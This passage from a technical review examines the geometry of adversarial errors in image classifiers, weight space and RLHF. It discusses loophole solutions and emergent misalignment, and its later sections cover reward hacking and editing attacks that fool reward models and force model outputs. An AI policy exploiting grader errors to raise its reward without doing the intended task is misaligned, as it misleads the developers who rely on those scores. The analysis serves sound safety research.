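| Ordinary network, one class | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

CLIP, which also matches pictures to text, gave similar results. At CLIP's full input size, the ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was just as high for a gibberish string as for "a photo of a bedroom".

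A toy model links dimension to distance. Suppose the set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the n-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

(n − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's half-axes and the second term counts only if √(d/6) is larger than R. The first term is easy to see. The ellipsoid can't reach towards the point in the n − d directions it lacks, and each of those adds 1/6 on average. In simulations with n = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full one.

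The model predicts that robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from random points. Both patterns appeared across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to 74%, and on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, a few classes with ratios of around 100 produced samples that people can recognise as horses, dogs or deer, while every sample from an ordinary network looked like static.

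### Dimension, volume and the starting point

A high dimension doesn't imply a large volume. A cube with sides of 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions has the maximum participation ratio. A box with ten sides of length 1 and the rest of length 0.05 has a ratio of about 31, but its volume is about 10^2160 times larger. An error set can also be close to inputs without having a large volume, as in the sphere networks, whose error sets were too small for random sampling to hit.

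Strictly speaking, the set of inputs that a network classifies confidently has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. Like an error set, it contains a small ball around each of its points. The set of inputs that people would call cats also has full dimension, because a cat photograph with a little noise added is still a cat photograph. The figure of 10 or 20 dimensions describes the photographs that people take, so comparing it with everything a network would accept overstates the mismatch.

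The sampling adds a more serious problem. A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat with high confidence, so the samples stay close to the noise they started from. A sample of N images of pure uniform noise has a participation ratio of about n/(1 + n/N). With n = 3,072 and a million samples, that is 3,063, almost exactly the value reported for the network. If the sampler started from single-colour images, which vary in only three ways, and the changes were just as small, the participation ratio would be close to 3.

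The headline number therefore mostly reflects the starting point. The experiment does show that a small change to nearly any noise image can make the network confidently classify it as a cat, and that adversarial training increases the change needed. But the correlation between dimension and distance is partly built into the experiment, because samples that move further have more chance to lose traces of the noise. The correlation can't show that high dimension causes the distances to be short.

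The 90% threshold complicates the comparison further. Robust networks usually give correctly classified test images only 60% to 70% confidence, so the threshold selects inputs that they classify with more confidence than they do most real photographs. One early robust network also fits the theory badly. Its ratio for frogs was 3,016, nearly the maximum, but its robust accuracy was 43%.

Even the ellipsoid model gives little support to the claim that networks must match the dimension of natural images. A squared distance of 50 means a distance of about 7, four times the longest change allowed at 8/255. By the formula, cutting the dimension from 250 to 20 would raise the distance from a random point by only 4%, from 21.7 to 22.6. Something other than dimension must account for most of the errors the best networks still make.

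The recognisable images of horses and dogs are the most persuasive part of the paper. They don't depend on any estimate of dimension and, like the "wormholes", they suggest that robust training moves a network's categories towards human ones.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the "squiggles"

Davis quotes a 2018 exchange in which two AI alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about the future of adversarial inputs. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns, meaning special inputs that look typical of the training data but break the intended labelling. He doubted that, by the time people tried to build general AI, anyone would have a competitive form of supervised learning without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He added that "you cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at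 least in any amount the universe could supply.

Christiano thought the problem was more likely one of size. Classifying every slightly changed image correctly takes a bigger network, and so more data, than classifying most images correctly. He guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a big enough network and enough data.

Christiano has been more accurate about the direction of change. Robust accuracy has risen with more data, better synthetic images and larger networks, and the best networks' remaining errors look more like human errors. More data also removed the quadratic network's errors on the concentric spheres. If invalid images cause most of the plateau in the scaling forecast, the plateau is not evidence for permanent squiggles.

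Yudkowsky's narrower prediction has held up well, though. Eight years later, AutoAttack, which is far from a powerful intelligence, still fools the best CIFAR-10 network on a quarter of a very easy test set, and people can still read most of those pictures. Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images, so it is a stretch to call them "competitive". If the forecast of 10^30 operations is roughly right, "enough" capacity and data is out of reach with present methods. These experiments do not support his stronger claim about computing power in general.

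Davis, who disclaims expertise, took the "wormholes" as a hint that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, replied that adversarial training seems to patch symptoms by making a network rely less on certain features. Results from Croce and colleagues partly support this. On a thousand CIFAR-10 images in heavy fog, an ordinary network scored 74%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22% and 39%. But Croce and colleagues also report that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, so its benefit extends beyond the attacks used in training.

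Dai's other objection is harder to answer with more computing power. Adversarial training requires a list of what the attacker may do and a correct label for every altered input. For photographs, trainers get both by assuming that no change within a set radius alters the correct label, though even this fails for about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. No such radius exists for a judgement such as how good a situation is. Someone would have to ask people about the altered cases one by one, which is slow, and people have "wormholes" of their own.

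## Whether the same geometry holds in weight space

Training searches over a network's weights much as an attacker searches over its inputs, but the space of weights is usually much larger. A 224×224 colour image has about 150,000 coordinates, while a language model can have billions of weights. If high dimension puts a misclassified image close to almost every image, it might also put a bad network close to almost every good one. The worrying kind of bad network is a loophole solution, a setting of the weights that reaches a low training loss in a way the designers didn't intend and does the wrong thing on other inputs.

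### The same sum with the roles reversed

The weights w and the input x are interchangeable in a linear score w·x, so Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small input changes also applies to weights. If no weight may move by more than ε, the change that raises the score most is v = ε·sign(x), which raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input's entries.

If the weights are random with typical size 1/√n and the input coordinates have typical size 1, changing every weight by 1% of its typical size can shift the score for one chosen input as much as changing every input coordinate by 0.01. Both shifts grow in proportion to √n.

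For a deep network with weights θ and output f(x; θ), the first-order expansion is

f(x; θ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇θf(x; θ)·Δ,

where ∇θf lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The best change of l2 length r points along this gradient and shifts the output by r times the gradient's length. As with changes to the input, the approximation is good only while the gradient keeps roughly the same direction. It works well in lazy training, where, as Wang and colleagues note, the network is locally linear.

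In a random two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units and 32×32 colour images, the weight gradient has length √(3,072/2), or about 39, and the output has a typical size of 0.71. A weight change of length 0.018 is therefore enough to flip a typical answer. That is 0.06% of the length of the first layer's weights, whereas flipping the answer through the image takes a change of about 1.8% of the image's length. For a single input, the output is even more sensitive to relative changes in the weights than in the image.

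### One set of weights for every input

An attacker can change each image differently, whereas training adjusts one set of weights for all images by following the average of the gradients from N training examples. If those gradients are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular, and their average is √N times shorter than any one of them. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a small weight change of fixed length would then be able to lower the loss on one chosen image about 224 times as much as it could lower the average loss.

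Real images resemble one another, which further constrains changes to the weights. In the two-layer network, a weight step that raises one image's output changes another's in proportion to the dot product of the two images and the share of hidden units active for both. A step that makes the network mislabel one dog photograph therefore also moves the outputs for similar photographs toward the wrong label, which raises their loss if their own labels are correct.

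The more outputs the data constrain, the less freely the weights can change without affecting those outputs. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights, any change to the weights will alter its scores on some of 50,000 varied images. But if engineers fine-tune a language model with 7.6 billion weights on 7,500 maths problems, and reward it only for right answers, then to first order all but at most 7,500 independent directions leave its expected reward on every problem unchanged. Changing the weights along some of those remaining directions could alter its behaviour on other inputs.

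Nothing pushes plain gradient descent along the free directions, because each step is a combination of the gradients from the training problems. For the same reason, the weights attached to unused input directions in Melamed and colleagues' networks stayed at their starting values. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately can drift a little along the free directions, and these directions change as training proceeds. A loophole solution could therefore be nearby without training moving towards it.

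### Isoperimetry with a billion weights

Engineers often draw a network's starting weights from a normal distribution, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them without any assumption about photographs. The figures below are an original calculation, not a published result. They assume a billion independent weights with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a typical weight vector has length σ√(10⁹), or about 31,600σ.

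If a set of networks has a total probability of one in a million, at least a share Φ(t/σ − 4.75) of all draws lies within a distance t of the set, since Φ(−4.75) is about one in a million. This share reaches 99% at t = 7.1σ, which is 0.02% of the typical length of a weight vector. So if one random network in a million had some unwanted property, nearly every random network would be within that distance of one that had it.

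The guarantee weakens quickly as the unwanted networks become rarer. For a set with probability exp(−cp), where p is the number of weights, the distance to the set is about √(2c) times the typical length of a weight vector.

| Probability of the set | Distance that reaches 99% of draws | Share of the typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7.1σ | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10^100 | 24σ | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10^1,000,000 | 2,150σ | 6.8% |
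| exp(−0.01p), or 1 in 10^4,300,000 | 4,470σ | 14% |
| exp(−0.5p), or 1 in 10^217,000,000 | 31,600σ | 100% |

A guaranteed distance of 100% is useless, because a move that long can set every weight to zero. The tiny probabilities in the lower rows are natural when a property depends on a fixed share of a billion weights.

These distances are upper limits, and a scattered set with the same probability could be much closer. The inequality applies equally to wanted and unwanted networks. It covers 99% of random draws, but trained networks are so rare that all of them could lie in the other 1%. Whether isoperimetry matters here therefore depends on how rare the unwanted networks are, which the inequality does not determine.

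### How rare a trained network is

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured this rarity for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They moved away from the trained weights in many random directions and found how far they could go in each before the model's predictions changed by a set amount (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01). From these distances they calculated the size of the region in which the model behaves almost identically, and then the probability that a draw from the starting distribution lands there.

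Uniformly chosen directions nearly always miss the long, thin parts of such a region, which makes the estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flat directions more often. Their estimate for Pythia 31M was still one in 10^360,000,000.

At that probability, the formula above gives a distance of about 40,700σ, with each weight measured in units of its own starting spread. The typical length is only about 5,600σ, so isoperimetry gives no useful guarantee. The exponent would have to be more than 50 times smaller for it to give one. The region may be larger than estimated. It also includes only near-copies of one model, so the set of all equally capable models is larger by an unknown amount.

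Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, adding a loss term that encouraged it to do badly on a separate set of images. The network fitted the training images but generalised poorly, so it resembles a loophole solution. By the end of training, the region around it had a smaller volume than the region around an ordinary network. This supports the "volume hypothesis", that training tends to find solutions that generalise because they take up more of weight space. But each measurement covers the region around only one network, and bad networks could take up more space in total, even with smaller regions, if there were enough of them.

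### Random slices through weight space

Training can reveal how widely good solutions extend. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, allowed networks to move only within a random slice of weight space:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random D × d matrix, and the optimiser adjusts only the d numbers in z. They raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance it achieves with ordinary training.

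To see why this works, suppose 1,000 weights must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. The solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions, so a random slice through the space meets it if the slice has at least ten dimensions. The number of dimensions a slice needs therefore measures how many conditions the weights must satisfy.

| Task | Network's weights | Slice dimensions needed |
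|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected network | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Simulated walking humanoid | 166,673 | 700 |
| The video game Pong, from pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
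| ImageNet photographs | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the slice dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every extra weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions.

These experiments measure dimension, not distance. A slice extends without limit, so a solution in it may be far from the starting point. Li and colleagues also caution that their results do not measure the solution set's volume.

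The row for random labels is the most relevant to loophole solutions. A network can fit such labels only by memorising them, and this took 190,000 dimensions, about 250 times as many as the same network needed for the true labels. On this measure, a solution that memorises is much harder to reach than one that learns the digits. That is encouraging, but the two results come from different tasks. The real digits had no easy shortcut, such as a mark in the corner that matched the label, and such a shortcut might need fewer dimensions than the intended solution.

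The measured dimension also depends on how well the optimiser searches. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that a slice may contain a solution the optimiser doesn't find, and settings such as the learning rate can change the result. Small networks that were pruned and then retrained often reached a low loss with fewer adjustable weights than random slices needed.

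### Gordon's escape theorem

In three dimensions, a random line usually meets a given plane but misses a given line. More generally, two random flat sets in D dimensions usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021) uses a theorem by Yehoram Gordon to extend this rule to curved sets of low-loss weights.

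They first project the low-loss set onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point, which records the directions in which low-loss weights lie. They then measure the projected set's Gaussian width,

w(S) = ½ × average over g of [max over x, y in S of g·(x − y)],

where g has independent standard normal entries. This is half the set's average extent along random directions, scaled up by about √D. A ball of radius 1 with m dimensions has a width of about √m, so the squared width acts like a dimension. The slice needs about

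d* = D − w(S)²

dimensions. Well below that, it almost certainly misses. Above it, the theory guarantees only that the slice meets a filled-in version of the projected set, so it could still pass through a gap.

For a bowl-shaped loss, this gives a formula that is easy to use. If the start is a distance R from the bottom and the low-loss region reaches a distance rᵢ along axis i, then the required dimension is at most about

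R²/(R² + r₁²) + … + R²/(R² + r_D²).

A steep axis, where rᵢ is small, adds nearly 1 to the bound, while a flat axis adds almost nothing. Suppose a network has a million axes, of which 1,000 are steep (rᵢ = 0.1R) and the rest are flat (rᵢ = 100R). The bound is then about 1,090. If the start is ten times closer to the bottom, the bound falls to about 500, because a set covers a larger range of directions when viewed from a closer point.

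Larsen and colleagues found both patterns in image classifiers with 20,500 to 272,500 weights. The chance of success jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of slice dimensions. Running 4, 8 or 16 steps of ordinary training before choosing the slice lowered the threshold for high accuracy. However, they tested the formula's numerical predictions only on artificial bowls. Nobody can calculate the Gaussian width of a real network's low-loss set, so they measured the threshold in the classifiers and inferred the width from it.

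Slices chosen using a completed training run need far fewer dimensions. Larsen and colleagues reached full accuracy with 20 to 60 dimensions by using the main directions in which the weights had moved. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) likewise reports a tenfold reduction in dimensions compared with random slices, with accuracy close to that of regular training. These results show that training paths stay close to a low-dimensional slice. They are weaker evidence about how easy solutions are to reach from the start, because the slice can be chosen only after training has found a solution.

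### Fine-tuning with 13 numbers

A pretrained language model is a much better starting point than random weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion weights, by adjusting only 13 numbers. Their method factors each weight matrix into its principal directions, UΣVᵀ, and adds

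UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed, so training changes only the numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and rewarded each correct final answer. Accuracy on new problems rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Training on worked solutions instead gave only 83% and 84%, respectively. They suggest that worked solutions force the model to absorb irrelevant details, while a reward carries little information besides whether the answer was right.

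The same approach worked on harder problems. Adjusting 13 numbers raised the average score across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and adjusting 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%. In larger models, adjusting fewer numbers was enough to get most of the possible improvement.

So better-scoring weights can be reached from pretrained ones, even within a slice with very few dimensions. But the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in a second evaluation with a different set-up, which suggests that a good part of the 15-point rise came from adapting to the test's format rather than from better reasoning. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that Llama models needed more trained numbers.

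*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes an even simpler result, in which training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered half of the performance gap. The researchers who found this thought the training brought out abilities the model already had.

### Better weights at random

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did without training steps altogether. They added independent normal noise to every weight of a pretrained model and measured the "solution density",

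δ(m) = the probability that the noise raises the score by at least m.

The experiments added random noise with standard deviation 0.001 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density of changes that improved the score rose steadily with model size, and for some tasks most random changes were improvements. Around untrained networks, improvements were too rare for random search to work.

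A density of about a half at m = 0 is expected. To first order, a change and its opposite have opposite effects, so about half of all small random changes should improve any score that training hasn't already maximised. Improvements of several points are stronger evidence, and they also became more common in larger models. But the comparison across sizes depends on the measure of distance. Noise of 0.001 per weight has an l2 length of about 22 in the smallest model and 179 in the largest, so by that measure the larger models also moved further.

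Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks in maths, coding, writing and chemistry, and the ones that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. Selecting networks by their score on one task would therefore tend to favour ones that had become worse at something unmeasured. This is a mild version of the concern about loophole solutions, and it arises in networks that are demonstrably close to the original.

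Gan and Isola also checked why scores rose. They tried 3,000 random changes to a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and had the best 50 of the resulting networks vote on each GSM8K answer. The group scored 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong. Some of those 12.3 points may come from voting rather than from better individual networks.

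The format fixes are the closest thing to a loophole in these experiments, because they raise the score without improving the maths. They are harmless, though, and the test did ask for that format. The experiments on slices, tiny updates and random noise show that useful solutions are within reach, but none of them tested for networks that score well and then behave badly in other situations, so they don't show how close those networks are.

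### A search without an adversary

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 against Yudkowsky's comparison of training with computer security. Attackers adapt to a defence, so one that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a method that works. On this view, the existence of bad weights nearby matters much less than the existence of adversarial inputs, because nothing is searching for the bad weights. Pope granted that users attack finished models and that a badly misaligned AI could become an adversary.

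Pope also argued from geometry that networks trained in similar ways on similar data should vary far less than the size of weight space suggests, and cited the low-dimensional training paths as evidence. In a toy simulation Pope cited, self-reinforcing patterns took over an imperfect search in 16 dimensions, but the results were very different in 1,000, which weakly suggests that such traps are rarer in high dimensions. Li and colleagues describe a related finding that, in high dimensions, points where the gradient vanishes are almost always saddles, which still have a way down, rather than valleys that trap the optimiser.

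One reply is that although training is neutral, it still searches for whatever scores well on the chosen loss and data. If a wrong solution scores better than the intended one, gradient descent will move toward it. Another reply is that a model may face situations unlike any in training, and rewarding only good actions during training doesn't determine what it will do there.

To see how the first reply works, let the loss be T + F, where T is what the designers meant to measure and F is the error in their measurement. If the gradients of T and F are nearly perpendicular, a small step of gradient descent lowers each in proportion to the square of its gradient's length. If F's gradient is a tenth as long as T's, F accounts for about 1% of the decrease in the loss. As the network approaches the best it can do on T, T's gradient shrinks and F's share grows.

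Averaging over the data protects better against scattered errors than against systematic ones. If 500 wrong labels have unrelated gradients, their combined gradient is only about 22 times as large as that of a single wrong label. If all 500 follow the same pattern, it can be up to 500 times as large. So Pope's argument is more convincing for scattered errors than for systematic ones, where the reply is strongest.

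Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network is a small example of the reply, since ordinary training moved it away from a perfect solution while the average loss kept falling. A larger example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, typically with flawed answers, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one such task to steer training towards other solutions, but found no strong run that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

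This result suggests that the data and the loss can favour a broadly bad solution without anyone searching for it. The starting model matters too, because Zhang and colleagues could use its internal activity to predict how well aligned it would be on particular questions after the narrow fine-tuning. Better-aligned solutions with low loss may still exist that none of their schedules reached.

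## Whether it holds for the outputs of a trained policy

Pope's argument that training contains no adversary is weaker when the training signal comes from another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. A second model, the policy, then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model's inputs are the policy's outputs, so its error set consists of the outputs it scores much higher than people would.

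Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, treat the policy as an adversary that adapts to the grader during training. The comparison with an attack on an image classifier is imperfect because an attacker starts from one photograph and may change it only within a perturbation budget, while a policy has no starting text to stay close to. The policy assigns a probability to every possible output, and training changes those probabilities. An output that the grader overrates can differ from a typical one by only a few words and still have almost no chance of appearing.

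### Counting token changes

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an output has T tokens, each drawn independently, and that a random output falls in the grader's error set with probability q. Let f be the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to replace to turn a given output into an error. Replacing one token changes f by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent variables, gives

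P(f ≤ average of f − t) ≤ exp(−2t²/T),

with the same limit on the chance that f exceeds its average by t or more. The bound on the average takes two steps.

1. f is zero for outputs in the error set, so it is zero with probability q.
2. Setting t equal to the average of f gives q ≤ exp(−2·average²/T), which rearranges to: average of f ≤ √(T·ln(1/q)/2).

For T = 1,000 and q = 1%, the average is at most √(1,000 × 4.605/2), or 48 changes. By the other half of the inequality, at most 1% of sequences need 48 or more changes beyond that average, so about 96 changes are enough for 99% of sequences.

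| Tokens T | Average changes needed, at most, for q = 1% | Share of the text | For q = one in a million | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 26 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% | 83 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 152 | 1.5% | 263 | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 480 | 0.5% | 831 | 0.8% |

The distance grows as the square root of T, like the earlier bound on how many coordinates an attacker must change.

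Some error sets are nearly as far away as the formula allows. Suppose each token comes from a favoured half of the vocabulary with probability ½, and the grader overrates any 1,000-token text with at least 537 favoured tokens. About 1% of texts have that many, and a typical text, with 500, needs 37 changes to reach the threshold. Other error sets are much closer. If the vocabulary has 50,000 equally likely tokens and the grader overrates any text containing a specific ten-token phrase, about one text in 10^44 contains it. The formula allows an average of 225 changes, but replacing existing tokens with the phrase takes at most 10.

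### Text whose tokens depend on one another

The tokens in real text aren't independent, so the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a policy answers in French 1% of the time and in English otherwise, and the grader overrates everything in French. Then q is 1%, but turning an English answer into a French one means replacing nearly every token.

An intermediate case is a text made of m independent passages, each T/m tokens long. The inequality now limits the number of passages that have to change, and changing one can take up to T/m token changes, so the average number of token changes is at most T·√(ln(1/q)/(2m)). For 1,000 tokens and q = 1%, that is 152 with 100 passages and 480 with ten. With two passages, the limit exceeds the length of the text. Real prose doesn't divide this neatly, so no single value of m describes it.

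To sample from a language model, a program draws a new random number for each token and uses it to pick from the probabilities the model gives. These draws are independent even though the tokens are not, so the original bound applies to the draws. An attacker who could replace an average of 48 draws out of 1,000 could force an error that normally happens 1% of the time. But one changed draw can alter every token after it. In the bilingual example, changing the first draw might be enough to switch the whole answer to French. An error that takes only a few changed draws may therefore still take many edits to the finished text.

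### Blind sampling and guided search

If q stays fixed, an overrated output appears about once every 1/q samples. Each of Tamber and colleagues' RLHF runs lasted roughly 640 steps, with four answers to each of 128 prompts per step, or about 330,000 answers per run. If q were fixed at one in 10 million, such a run would have a 3% chance of producing at least one overrated answer.

A search that uses the grader itself can do far better. The spheres network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet gradient search found errors close to typical points. Text is harder to search this way because a token can't be changed by a small amount. The HotFlip attack gets around this by using the gradient to predict which replacement tokens will raise the score, then testing the most promising ones.

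Tamber and colleagues compared HotFlip with two attacks that use only the reward model's scores. Each attack took an answer that people had rejected and edited it to make the reward model score it above the answer they had preferred. The attack tested 256 edited versions at each step and kept the best, for up to 512 steps. The table gives each attack's success rate and average number of edits against an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, and against one also trained on several kinds of attack.

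| Attack | Uses gradients | Ordinary reward model | Adversarially trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, and deleted, doubled or swapped words | No | 93.3%, 98 edits | 62.7%, 276 edits |
| HotFlip | Yes | 95.3%, 94 edits | 64.7%, 272 edits |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by another language model | No | 99.3%, 49 edits | 97.0%, 83 edits |

(It is a coincidence that 49 is so close to the 48 calculated above. Those were changes to random independent tokens, with a known q.)

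Using the gradient gave no clear advantage here. The most effective attack didn't use it, and its 49 edits took about 12,000 evaluations by the reward model. Unlike blind sampling, these attacks keep changes that raise the score and build on them. Tamber and colleagues count every win for an edited answer as an error, so a few wins might reflect edits that really improved the answer. Such improvements can't explain success rates above 90%, since many of the edits produce nonsense.

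Tamber and colleagues found that robustness didn't necessarily rise with size or accuracy across a family of well-known reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### How training raises the probability of an error

Reinforcement learning also keeps what scores well, so q doesn't stay fixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a toy example in which a policy chooses among a few completions and has one adjustable number for each. On average, an update moves completion i's number by an amount proportional to

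πᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward),

where πᵢ is the completion's current probability and rᵢ its score. A rare completion gets almost no push at first. If its score is above average, though, each push makes it more likely, which makes the next push stronger. Two of the completions had the highest scores from the grader but a low true value. Ordinary training converged on those two, and the true reward collapsed.

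In a language model, completions also share weights, so training on one changes the probability of others that the policy has never produced. Suppose the grader gives a little credit for each favoured token, and badly overrates texts with 600 or more of them out of 1,000. If half of all tokens are favoured, about one text in 7 billion has that many, so sampling would almost never find one. But a text with 510 favoured tokens scores slightly higher than one with 490, so training gradually raises the share of favoured tokens. At 55%, about one text in 1,200 is badly overrated, and at 60%, about half are. Many small changes add up, as in the linearity argument, but across tokens instead of pixels.

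If a grader's score jumps only inside the error set, training has no such slope to follow. The policy then has to produce an overrated output by chance before training can reinforce it. So the probability that training reaches an error depends on the scores around the error set as well as on q.

Developers often limit how far a policy moves from the original by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without doing what the designers wanted, but that some recent projects leave it out. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and the grader scores all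 outputs equally, except for a set with a one-in-a-million original probability that it overrates by 1.4 points. The set's multiplier is then about 1.2 million times that of the other outputs, and its probability rises to 55%.

Moving all of a policy's probability into a set that originally had probability q requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/q). If q is one in a million, the minimum is 13.8 nats, which can look small because it averages 0.014 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer.

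*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this process can put probability on outputs that were rare or absent in the comparisons the grader learned from. Accurate predictions on those comparisons are therefore weak evidence that the grader will be reliable during the policy's training.

Some reward hacking doesn't depend on high-dimensional geometry. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model was trained to answer questions about charts with a reward that checked only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Any wrong answer in the right format earned the full reward, so the policy could raise its reward without finding a rare or hidden error.

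### Direct optimisation and policy training compared

Very few studies have optimised against the same grader both directly and through policy training, and none of those described here tested whether the dimension of the outputs matters.

The closest comparison is in an appendix to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which tests two ways of training a language model with its certainty about its own answers as the score. One method used gradients to raise certainty directly. The other, a policy-gradient method, used certainty only to decide which sampled answers to make more likely. Direct optimisation raised certainty quickly and at first improved accuracy, but the model then collapsed. The policy-gradient method stayed stable and ended with better performance.

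This fits the idea that a gradient through the grader finds errors sooner, but it isn't a clean test. Both methods changed the model's weights rather than searching over outputs. The model was also its own grader, so the direct method could raise the score by making the model more confident in whatever it wrote, without finding any unusual output.

Image generators allow a more natural comparison, because a gradient can pass from the grader's score through the pixels and into the generator. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to this gradient are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. It then shows that generators trained with reinforcement learning also hack a wide range of rewards, getting high scores for unrealistic pictures full of visual artifacts. The experiments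 don't measure how much sooner or more often the direct methods would have failed.

Tamber and colleagues ran editing attacks on reward models and also trained policies against those models, but they didn't count how many of the policies' answers fell in the error set. The attacks alone therefore can't show how much of that set ordinary training would reach.

### Dimension and control over a model's outputs

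Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, varied dimension in an attack on the model that writes the text, not on a grader. A language model first turns each input token into a list of numbers, its activations. Fort used gradients to look for a change to the activations of the first few input tokens that would make the model output an exact string of random tokens.

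The longest output string that the attack could force about half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens it controlled. It shrank in proportion when the attack could change only some of the activation values, or when one change had to work for several inputs. In the Pythia models, controlling one token's activations could force between 24 and 128 output tokens.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues later ran a similar test for a different purpose. They placed one adjustable vector in front of a text and trained only that vector until the model could reproduce the text with over 99% of its tokens correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The limit depended on how unpredictable the text was to the model, not on its length.

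| Model | Numbers in one activation vector | Random output tokens fixed per vector, Fort | Tokens of random words per vector, Kuratov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | not tested |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 65 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | not tested | 316 |

Fort proposed that models are vulnerable because an attacker controls many more dimensions of the input than the output has. In the Pythia models, the attacker needed 15 to 25 bits of control over the activations for each bit of output. Replacing input tokens was about 200 times weaker per token than changing activations, and in the smallest Pythia model the attacker needed roughly eight input tokens to control each output token. Measured in bits, however, the two attacks on that model differed by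 a factor of only 2.6, because a token carries far less information than a vector of activations.

These results support a link between dimension and control, but other factors matter too. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia 1.4B use vectors of the same size, yet Kuratov and colleagues could store more than twice as many random tokens in a Llama vector. Fort also found less control in the largest Pythia model than in the second largest.

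The attacks also had no limit on perturbation size. Fort left such limits to future work, so the experiment measures how much an attacker can control, not how close the nearest error is.

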